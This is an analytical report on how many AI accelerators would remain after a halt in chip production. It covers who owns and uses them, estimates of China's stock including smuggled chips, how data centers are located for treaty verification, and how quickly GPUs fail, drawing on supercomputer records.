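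A halt in mid-2027 would leave about 67 million H100e if the stock grew at the rate implied by Epoch's forecast for 2028, or 81 million if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year. It would also leave more Rubin chips, which are only beginning to ship in late 2026. Growth of 2.6-fold a year is about 8 percent a month, so delaying the halt by three months would leave 27 percent more computing power.

The timing of a halt matters about as much as the uncertainty in the estimates. If Epoch's total of 31 million were wrong by a factor of one and a half, the error would equal about five months of growth, which is less than the difference between a halt today and one a year from now. The error would still be large, since half of 31 million is more than all the computing power that existed in mid-2025.

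## Where the accelerators are and how many could be found

Most of the world's AI accelerators are in the United States and belong to a few American companies. But outside researchers can match less than half of the world's AI computing power to an address. The rest includes chips in older Google and Amazon data centers, chips in university server rooms, and chips smuggled into China. If chip production stopped, a government trying to control the existing chips would first have to find them.

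### Owners and users

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 14 million of the about 20 million H100e sold. Google owned the most, about 5 million, and Meta owned 2.3 million.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind these figures, credits chips to the company that controls them, even if investors or a data-center developer own a share. Rented chips count as the cloud company's, so the database credits almost none to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent from a competitor, xAI. The deal covers Colossus 1, a data center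 with about 300,000 H100e, and part of its larger successor, Colossus 2.

The five developers with the most computing power use less than half of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic had 1 million or more, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together, these three had 20 to 30 percent of the chips then running. The AI labs inside Google and Meta had perhaps another 15 percent, which brings the five developers to between 35 and 45 percent. Google and Meta use about half of their chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see or, in Google's case, serving cloud customers. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting those chips would add about 5 points. Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that the figures for the labs at Google and Meta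 are the least certain.

Nobody has a full breakdown of the other half. Epoch AI lists the likely users as smaller language-model developers, companies running freely available models, and people working on images, video, biology or robotics. After a halt, the chips' owners could move them from one group to another as rental contracts ended. Google and Amazon would then have more say than Anthropic over which projects continued.

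### Which countries hold the chips

More than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and the share is growing, according to Epoch AI estimates that the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in November. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had very little. The two American shares come from different data, so the lower one doesn't mean that the share fell.

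The American share by location is close to the 71 percent that the five hyperscalers own, but the two figures measure different things, since hyperscalers also build data centers abroad and many other companies build in the United States. One of the largest sites outside the country is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, which has 473 megawatts of power for its computers.

This concentration would make a treaty easier to enforce. Scher and Thiergart point out that when only a few countries hold most of the chips, inspections depend on the cooperation of fewer governments.

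### Two estimates of China's stock

China is the second-largest holder of accelerators and the hardest to count, because its companies get chips in several ways, some of them illegal. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried two methods of counting, with two writers who worked separately and compared their answers only at the end.

In the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up China's supply and got 2.8 million H100 equivalents, about an eighth of the world total at the end of 2025.

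| Source of computing power | Central estimate, H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident in the estimate of legal imports, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. About 1.5 million Nvidia H20s account for nearly half of that estimate, and they run trained models better than their H100e rating suggests. The count of Chinese-made chips relies partly on company reports, and Zakaria doubts that all of those chips perform as advertised.

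For smuggled chips he started from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024. For 2025 he ran a simulation that drew random values for the uncertain quantities 200,000 times to see how the totals varied. He raised his central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia equipment.

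Zakaria calls the rented chips "the mother of all uncertainties." He counted data centers that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, and added an allowance for unreported ones. Foreign governments could cut off access to these chips. The other three sources come to about 1.8 million H100e inside China, about 9 percent of the world total and roughly what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

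Zakaria also thinks the distance to China would prevent Chinese developers from using the rented chips for large training runs. It would if they split a run between China and Malaysia, but a run inside one Malaysian data center would not depend on a fast link to China. The owner's consent and the law therefore seem more likely obstacles.

In the second part, which ChinaTalk published the next day, Nick Corvino worked backward from the demand. His calculation had four steps:

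1. He estimated that Chinese AI services, from chatbots and video generators to surveillance, need 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business customers were the largest single group, with about 50,000.
2. Chips that serve users are not busy all the time. He assumed that they work at 55 percent of capacity, so serving those users takes about 431,000 H100e.
3. He put China's training and research at 298 million H100e-hours a year, starting from the figures that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adding half again for underreporting. If a training chip does 2,336 hours of useful work a year, that requires about 128,000 H100e.
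4. The two groups add up to about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any moment, and dividing by 0.20 gives 2.8 million.

The last step divides by 20 percent, which multiplies the earlier result by five. The 20 percent comes from conversations and from ranges that other people have suggested, and Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. Using 10 percent gives 5.6 million H100e, and using 30 percent gives 1.9 million. The match between the two methods' totals is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and Corvino accepts that both might be wrong in ways that cancel out. The reported totals also vary slightly. Corvino gives his colleague's figure as 2.7 million, while ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later summarized the pair as 2.5 to 2.8 million.

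Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a larger figure for smuggling, with a central estimate of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This combines two estimates. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Adjusting for undetected smuggling, false allegations and shipments that never reached China gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the amount each might sell, which gives about 700,000.

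Most of the uncertainty concerns how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators have detected 25 percent of it, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. After that estimate, in September 2026, researchers found that trade data was consistent with smugglers sending more than $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

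Adding Epoch AI's smuggling estimate to its figure of about 1.2 million H100e for legal imports and Chinese production gives a total of about 1.9 million H100e in China. Zakaria's total is close, at 1.8 million, but he used Epoch AI's data for most legal imports and for Huawei's chips, so the agreement supports little beyond the smuggling estimate.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI's list of large AI data centers grew from 96 sites in late November 2026 to 99 by the end of the month. The list's combined IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves, rose from 15.1 to 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. A site can be several buildings with the same owner or operator, usually less than 10 kilometers apart. Texas has 15 of the listed sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and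 Iowa have four each.

| Site | Owner | IT power, megawatts | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These five sites hold about 4.9 million H100e, more than chip companies had sold worldwide by mid-2024. New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium chips do fewer operations per watt. The figures also change quickly. In the few days between the two versions of the list, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 1.1 million to almost 1.5 million H100e.

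Epoch AI has not published a total in H100e for all 99 sites, but its *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46 percent of the world's running AI computing power as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The estimate comes from comparing the listed sites with Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide chip sales. The 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten reported came from an earlier version of the list. Since then, companies have opened large new sites, and Epoch AI has added more sites to the list. A data center may be missing from the list because Epoch AI hasn't studied it yet.

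### If every listed site were lost

Suppose all 99 sites stopped working in early December 2026. Chip companies had sold about 31 million H100e by the middle of the year and, at recent growth rates, about 36 million by early September. If installation takes three months, only those 36 million were running in early December.

H100e remaining = total running × (1 − share at listed sites)

H100e remaining = 36 million × (1 − 0.46) ≈ 19 million

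That is more than the 12 to 16 million the world had running at the end of 2025, and about eleven times what OpenAI was using then. Losing the 99 best-known sites would set the world's computing power back about a year.

The 46 percent figure is consistent with Epoch AI's data on individual sites. The five largest average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If the other sites were equally efficient, 15.7 gigawatts would come to about 17 million H100e, close to the 16.6 million that is 46 percent of 36 million. Older sites are probably less efficient, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

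The estimate of how many chips would survive has a wide range. If Epoch AI has the world total right but has misjudged what the listed sites contain, the surviving chips would come to between 8 million H100e (if the sites hold 79 percent of the total) and 25 million (if they hold 30 percent). If the sites do hold 16.6 million H100e and the error is in the world total, the same percentages imply a total of 21 million to 55 million, leaving about 4 million to 39 million. Even 4 million is more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

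Owners would also have some chips they had not yet installed. Sales between early September and early December probably came to 7 to 10 million H100e. Many of those chips were meant for the listed sites, so their owners would need to find other buildings with enough electricity and cooling.

### What makes up the rest

The surviving 19 million H100e would not all be in small or secret places. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, covers the United States better than other countries, and studies the largest sites first. Much of the unlisted computing power therefore probably belongs to the same big companies, in older or smaller buildings or abroad. A government with access to company records could find those chips quickly.

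Epoch AI says that data centers below 100 megawatts are less likely to attract attention and could also add up to a significant amount of computing power. At 1,100 H100e per megawatt, a site just under 100 megawatts could hold about 100,000 H100e, as much as OpenAI used in total at the end of 2023. A hundred such sites would hold 10 million H100e.

The world has many data centers to search. A 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts and that 10,000 to 30,000 had more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100e. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centers in the United States. These counts include ordinary data centers that run websites and company software. Most of those probably have few AI chips or none, but searchers would still have to rule them out.

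Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which makes them harder to trace. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, they found that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips sold by the end of 2025 belonged to identifiable companies. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a general category of other owners, which includes both smaller companies that researchers know about and buyers that nobody has identified.

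These figures are described as numbers of chips, but they make sense only as H100 equivalents (H100e). By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s alone, so they must have owned far more than 1.12 million chips. The 1.12 million figure also appears to leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its China figures on April 30, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had fixed a bookkeeping error that made the category of other owners about 1 million H100e too large. That correction was about as large as Anthropic's entire supply, so estimates of this part of the stock are very uncertain.

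Universities and ordinary companies also have AI chips, usually in small numbers. Their purchases leave records, and Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have little trouble getting data on academic purchases. Smuggled chips are harder to trace because both sellers and buyers have reasons to avoid leaving records. The MIRI team wrote in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI's later central estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents falls within that range.

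### How researchers find a data center

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or another organization's database. It first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Researchers then searched satellite images of Madison County and found large buildings on newly cleared land. They recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. Researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for the buildings of Meta's Prometheus data center.

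In satellite images, Epoch AI's researchers look for three features that together set a modern AI data center apart from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment.** AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units, often rows of boxes with large fans, usually stand on the roof or beside the building.
- **Backup generators.** Most sites have a line of diesel generators in case the main power fails.
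- **A substation.** Almost every site eventually connects to the electricity grid and needs equipment nearby to handle the supply.

Much of the remaining information is in public documents. In the United States, companies normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application can include the number of generators, the site's owner and the number of buildings planned. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI data centers it is increasingly often much lower.

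The researchers then estimate how much computing power a site has. They use each cooling unit's type, size and fans to estimate how much heat it can remove, multiply by the number of units, and allow for heat that doesn't come from the computers. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit document implies about 212 megawatts.

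To convert a site's estimated power use into a number of chips, Epoch AI needs to know which chips the site uses. Companies seldom disclose this, so Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. It would assume, for example, that a Microsoft data center that opened by mid-2025 had Nvidia's B200s. The final H100e figure includes errors from both the power estimate and the inferred chip type. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

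Several independent sources make an estimate more reliable. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at Abilene, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Errors still happen, as at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

The method works less well where governments do not publish permits, which is one reason the list is less complete for other countries. Some large data centers also have no obvious cooling equipment visible from above, including a standard Amazon design that can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become rarer as chips use more power. Even when researchers have measured a site well, they may not know who rents the chips inside.

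### Where detection becomes unreliable

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most data centers with at least 10,000 H100e, which use about 10 megawatts, as long as nobody is deliberately hiding them. Below that size, detection quickly gets harder, and they think satellites are no help at 100 H100e.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their figure of 10,000 mainly on a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that this does not establish a lower limit, since a more determined search might find smaller sites and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But they also think nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

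Monitoring electricity use has a similar limit because large AI data centers, cryptocurrency mines and some factories all draw a lot of power day and night. Scher and colleagues would therefore send inspectors to any site with unusually high consumption, including aluminum smelters.

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues set out how quickly governments should find clusters of each size. The deadlines closely follow the time a cluster of that size would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

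| Cluster size, H100e | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

On the first day, inspectors would go to the largest data centers and make sure nobody removed any chips. They would find clusters of about 1,000 chips mainly through sales records, because chip designers and server makers know who their customers were. For smaller clusters, the team expects governments to depend more on owners coming forward, payments for handing chips over, and police work against illegal dealers. The search would also use interviews and whistleblowers, who would be particularly valuable for checking on a foreign government. The team's ratings of these methods are judgments, since no government has tried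 such a search.

Scher and colleagues expect most of the chips to be found early, even though most clusters are small. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips, and they fit it to public data on AI supercomputers. That data is probably most complete for the largest and best-known clusters, so the fit may overstate how concentrated the chips are.

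Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves. Inspectors would first count the chips at declared sites, install cameras and check that no chips leave, which could begin right away if governments let them in. Later, chips could report their own locations by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world, but existing chips would need better protection against tampering before anyone could trust those reports. Tracking works best for new chips, which inspectors can follow from the factory onward. After a halt in production there would be no new chips, and inspectors would have only past sales records for the chips already sold.

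Koopmanschap and Barten think records could account for all but roughly a million H100e, or about 5 percent, of the chips sold by the end of 2025. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is more than three times the 300,000 H100e that Plan A's estimate would leave unfound. Neither figure comes from a search. Under MIRI's draft, a million H100e could matter even if they were scattered. If a thousand owners had 1,000 each, every one of them could complete a forbidden training run in about 12 days.

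## How long the existing chips would last

Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at a few years, and some writers on the finances of AI say one to three. Records from large computers suggest slower losses, probably 2 to 9 percent of chips a year while they are young. The estimate becomes much less certain after about five years, because the newest chips haven't run long enough for anyone to know how they age.

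### Broken, interrupted and out-of-date chips

A chip fails permanently when part of it, or of the circuit board that carries it, breaks beyond repair. Far more often, an error stops the program the chip is running, and an operator resets the chip or restarts the server. The owner loses minutes or hours, but the chip then works as before. A chip can also become obsolete, when it still works but its owner could earn more by using its electricity and space for a newer one.

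After a production halt, only permanent failures would shrink the stock of chips, though interruptions would reduce how much work it could do. Obsolescence would mostly stop mattering, because nobody could buy newer chips.

The public argument about chip lifespans mixes these up, partly because it is about accounting. A company that buys chips spreads their reported cost over the years it expects to use them, a practice called depreciation, so a longer expected life means higher reported profits today. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports that Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks big technology companies assume lives that are too long. Burry estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

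Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, makes a similar case in *Lifespan of AI Chips*. Companies spread the cost of chips over five or six years, but he puts their useful life at one to three. He attributes the shorter life to physical wear and obsolescence, and gives a single figure for both. His only evidence for wear is an estimate by an unnamed architect at Google.

His evidence for obsolescence is better. In a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, he notes that an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour at the peak and about $2.10 in December 2025, when an A100 rented for $1.35. He thinks these prices barely cover running costs. He expects that once Blackwell chips are plentiful, no rental price will justify running H100s in data centers that are short of electricity.

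But electricity is a small part of the H100's rental price. Modern data-center GPUs draw 700 watts or more, according to Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. If cooling and other equipment use as much again, an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatt-hours per hour of work. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 14 cents, a fifteenth of the December 2025 rent.

Owners therefore retire an H100 mainly because a better chip could use the same power. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* gives the example of a newer Nvidia chip that draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. An owner with a fixed supply of electricity would rather fill the building with the newer chips. After a halt, owners could not buy newer chips, and as chips failed, they would free electricity and space for the older ones that still worked.

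Ma also reports a reply to Burry from the research firm Alpine Macro, whose analysts say that software has made the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that for inference, more old chips can often replace new ones. They wrote the note to reassure investors, but both points would matter more after a halt, when owners would have no alternative to old chips.

### The evidence for short lives

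The claim that AI chips survive only one to three years comes from one person, described as a principal architect for generative AI at Google. An investor who posts as Tech Fund quoted this person, and Shilov reported the quotation but says he could not verify who the architect was. According to Shilov's article, GPUs in cloud data centers work at 60 to 70 percent of capacity and typically survive one to two years, or three at most.

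Goedecke thinks the quotation came from an interview arranged by Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer questions. He suspects that such interviews reward people for sounding certain. In the version he reproduces, the architect says that after "constant high utilization rate for a year or two" the lifespan would be three years at most. The "year or two" seems to describe how long the chips had been heavily used, but the retelling presented it as their lifespan. The architect gave no failure count.

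A better argument for short lives uses data from Meta, which trained its language model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. During 54 days of that run, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. Shilov attributes 148 of them to GPU failures, including failed links between GPUs, and another 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. He concludes that the chips would fail at about 9 percent a year. He doesn't show the steps, but the numbers fit:

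Failures per chip in 54 days = (148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.34 percent

Failures per chip in a year = 1.34 percent × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1 percent

Epoch AI used the same run but counted 268 GPU-related failures, probably because it included smaller categories of fault. That is a failure rate of about 11 percent a year, or one failure per chip every nine years.

Both counts overestimate permanent losses. Epoch AI points out that a failure doesn't always end a chip's life, so it treats nine years as the shortest average life consistent with the data. Meta's engineers could have fixed many of the faults by resetting or reseating a GPU. But 54 days is too short a period to show the effects of ageing, and Shilov thinks GPUs probably fail more often after their first year. So 9 percent is a cautious figure for chips in their first few years and only a guess for older ones.

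### What older machines show

The most detailed record of GPU ageing comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analyzed the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. By the end of the records, 4,220 of them, or 22 percent, had lost contact with their server or had a memory error that the chip could detect but not correct. Both kinds of event often led to the GPU's replacement.

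ORNL's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that Titan's GPUs began failing in 2016 because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their circuit boards. Min and colleagues found that failures in which a GPU lost contact with the computer peaked at an age of about three and a half years. Memory errors peaked at about the same age and again later. GPUs that did more work or sat farther from the cool air failed more often.

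Temperature made a large difference. Titan's GPUs sat in three stacked cages per cabinet, and cold air entered from below. Goedecke reads the Oak Ridge survival curves as showing that over 95 percent of GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of the best-placed GPUs in that cage still worked, as did over 60 percent of the worst-placed. Those figures imply losses of at most about 2 percent and 8 percent a year. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical analysis of the same data, confirms that GPUs in the top cage survived less well.

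Titan also received replacement GPUs, which a stock of chips would not have after a halt. It used more than 30,000 GPUs in its 18,688 slots, so Oak Ridge must have brought in over 10,000 after the start of 2016. That is more than twice the number of recorded failures in the older batch, which suggests that the lab replaced thousands of boards before they failed. Those boards would otherwise have kept corroding.

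Epoch AI uses a much lower average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU, from an earlier study of Titan. At that rate, 18,688 GPUs would have failed about 39,000 times in six years, nine times the 4,220 first failures in the older batch. Min and colleagues found only a few failures among the newer GPUs, and repeat failures probably do not explain the whole difference. The failures behind the 2.9-year average probably include many that did not end a GPU's service.

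Titan's successor, Summit, had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs, according to *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*. Oak Ridge planned to retire it after five years but ran it for almost six, until November 2024. Summit provided more than 200 million node hours (a node is one server), according to *2024 Notable System Changes* (2024) from the laboratory's computing facility, OLCF. In its last month it was still running at almost full power, with about 0.5 percent of its nodes idle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Summit supercomputer gets virtual farewell on Zoom*.

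Summit's record is consistent with low GPU losses but doesn't prove them. The 0.5 percent idle figure covers nodes with no work, not nodes awaiting repair. Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had bought a second set of GPUs, but the laboratory could have replaced hundreds or thousands from spares without outsiders noticing. V100s also draw less power than today's accelerators, which may help them last.

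Statements from cloud companies also suggest that chips can last for years, but this evidence has similar gaps. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server and that its A100s were sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Nvidia began making A100s in 2020, so Amazon's oldest could have been more than five years old. But a server can stay in service while technicians replace the GPUs inside it, and Goedecke notes that Amazon might have had unused A100s to swap in.

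Google says it still runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. This rules out a hard limit of three years, but it doesn't establish a failure rate. A company that lost 30 percent of its chips every year would still have about 6 percent running after eight years, and could truthfully say the same. Goedecke also cites an anonymous commenter whose university cluster lost fewer than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, which would be less than 4 percent a year.

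### Errors that leave the chip intact

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 A100 and A40 GPUs, both from the generation before the H100, produced 63,253 serious errors, an average of about 75 per GPU. An error of this kind does not necessarily mean that the chip has died.

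Most of the errors came from very few chips. About 39,000 were uncontained memory errors, 99 percent of them from a single GPU. Operators could clear almost every kind of error by resetting the GPU or restarting its server. Six GPUs had uncorrectable memory errors, and four ran out of spare memory to replace faulty parts. Most of these cases came up while the university was still testing the machine, and Cui and colleagues think university staff probably replaced the chips.

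These numbers suggest that memory faults permanently disabled about 1 percent of the GPUs over more than two years. The study doesn't report how many GPUs the operators replaced for other reasons, so a full loss rate can't be calculated from it. Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, and its H100s were too new to judge.

Interruptions can still waste a lot of time. When one chip in a training run stops, the others usually have to stop too, and the run restarts from the last saved copy of the model. In a presentation on memory errors, Foster, Gropp and colleagues give the example of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained on 992 A100s. The run took 54 days, and errors used up 18 of them.

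Cui and colleagues found that each of Delta's GPU servers was available 99.5 percent of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day. From simulations of larger systems, they concluded that operators would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than the work itself required, to cover for those out of service. After a halt, developers would have to take these spares from the existing stock, so a run that needed 100,000 chips might tie up as many as 120,000.

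### How much would be left

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that failures had removed about 7 percent, and at most 27 percent, of all the computing capacity installed over the years, so the yearly loss is smaller. The estimate comes from a model because nobody counts retired chips. The model assumes that chips last five years on average, roughly midway between Epoch AI's readings of the Titan and Llama 3 data. Changing the average to three or nine years barely altered the model's estimate of how fast total capacity was growing, presumably because most chips were too new to have failed under any of these assumptions.

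If a constant fraction f of the working chips fails each year, the number left after t years is:

Chips left = N × (1 − f)ᵗ

where N is the number working on the day of the halt. Three rates cover the range of the evidence. About 2 percent a year matches the better-cooled GPUs in Titan, and 9 percent is the rate Shilov derived from Meta's run. A loss of 30 percent a year gives an average life of about 2.8 years, close to the low figure that Epoch AI took from Titan and to what the unnamed architect described.

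| Years after the halt | 2 percent lost each year | 9 percent lost each year | 30 percent lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% left | 91% left | 70% left |
| 3 | 94% left | 75% left | 34% left |
| 5 | 90% left | 62% left | 17% left |
| 10 | 82% left | 39% left | 3% left |

Half of the chips would fail in just over seven years if 9 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, and in under two years if 30 percent did.

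If the halt came at the end of 2026, with 45 to 50 million H100e sold, the 9 percent rate would leave 28 to 31 million after five years, about as much as the world had in mid-2026. The 30 percent rate would leave around 8 million, still more than four times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even at that rate, the stock would take about eleven years to fall to 1 million H100e. People who worry about the absolute number of chips could not count on wear to remove the danger soon, but the total would still shrink every year, which matters if progress depends on growing computing power.

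Chips probably don't fail at a constant rate. Epoch AI's model uses a bell curve with an average life of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5, so few chips fail early and many fail at about the same age. The age of the stock therefore matters, and most of it would be less than two years old. If the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year, about 72 percent of it would still work after three years, close to the 75 percent that would remain with a constant loss of 9 percent a year. Only about 29 percent would still work after five years, and about 1 percent after eight.

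Epoch AI's five-year average is probably too short, because the two figures it averages both count failures that chips survived. But the shape of the curve is plausible. For example, thousands of Titan's boards began to fail within a short period because the same type of resistor corroded, more than three years after Oak Ridge had switched them on. Nvidia's B300 supplied nearly half of the world's capacity for agentic inference by mid-2026. A hidden weakness in that design could remove a large part of the stock over a year or two, and B300s are too new for anyone to rule one out.

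### Keeping chips working without new ones

Owners today have little reason to use old chips sparingly. Shilov notes that running GPUs less would make them last longer, but that cloud companies would then take longer to recover what they paid. After a halt, owners could replace a broken chip only with a weaker one from an older factory, if at all, so they would have more reason to make their chips last.

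Chips would probably last longer at lower clock speeds, because they could run at a lower voltage and would give off less heat. Nobody has published figures for how much longer modern accelerators would last, so the gain is uncertain. If, for example, slowing every chip by a fifth cut yearly losses from 9 percent to 5 percent, the slowed chips would do almost as much work over ten years as chips run at full speed (equal to 6.3 years of the original stock running at full speed, compared with 6.5). After ten years, 60 percent of the slowed chips would still work, compared with 39 percent of the others. A government that expected a long halt might prefer slower chips, but a laboratory racing a rival probably would not.

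Better cooling would reduce failures without slowing the chips. The difference between the best- and worst-placed GPUs in the Titan supercomputer suggests that air temperature alone can raise annual losses from 2 percent to 8 percent. As chips failed, operators could also stop using the hottest positions first and spread out the surviving chips.

Salvaging parts from broken servers would become more important each year. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs that work as a unit. If 9 percent of GPUs failed each year at random, 62 percent would still work after five years, but only about 2 percent of the servers would still have all eight working. Technicians would have to move working GPUs out of damaged servers to rebuild complete ones. This is easier with thousands of identical machines in one building, so large data centers would keep more of their capacity than small or hidden clusters, whose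 owners could not openly ask for parts.

Some failed GPUs could be repaired, especially where the fault is on the circuit board. Titan's GPUs failed because of a resistor, which can be made without an advanced factory. High-bandwidth memory is harder to repair because the manufacturer seals it in a package with the processor. The chips therefore contain spare memory, and Cui and colleagues report that an A100 can replace up to 512 faulty rows with spare ones. Once the spares run out, a new memory fault can make the GPU unusable even if its processor still works.

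Operators can also avoid some faults by giving up speed. The least reliable hardware on Delta's GPUs was a small built-in processor that speeds up the GPU by taking over work from the server. Over 99 percent of its errors left the GPU unusable until someone reset it or restarted the server. Cui and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud division recommends switching this processor off for stability.

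The other parts of a data center wear out too. GPUs caused none of Delta's eight system-wide outages. Three came from the network, two from the storage system, two from maintenance, and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. By Epoch AI's count, more than a third of the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run had causes other than GPUs.

Summit needed new equipment to run for its extra year. OLCF (2024) reports that Summit's storage system, which had 32,494 hard drives, was failing and that the laboratory had to replace it. Hard drives, pumps, fans and power supplies don't depend on leading-edge factories, so manufacturers could keep making them if only those factories stopped. Server processors and the fastest network switches would be harder to replace, because companies make many of them on advanced processes. A war that cut shipping or damaged power grids could make even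 the simple parts scarce, leaving working GPUs idle.

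## What a fixed stock of chips could train

A small fraction of the chips left after a production halt could repeat the training runs behind well-known AI models. Building better models would be harder, because developers have so far improved their models by using more chips and finding better methods at the same time. Nobody knows how well the methods would keep improving if the number of chips stopped growing.

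### How long a training run takes

The length of a run depends on its size and on the speed of the chips that share the work:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved)

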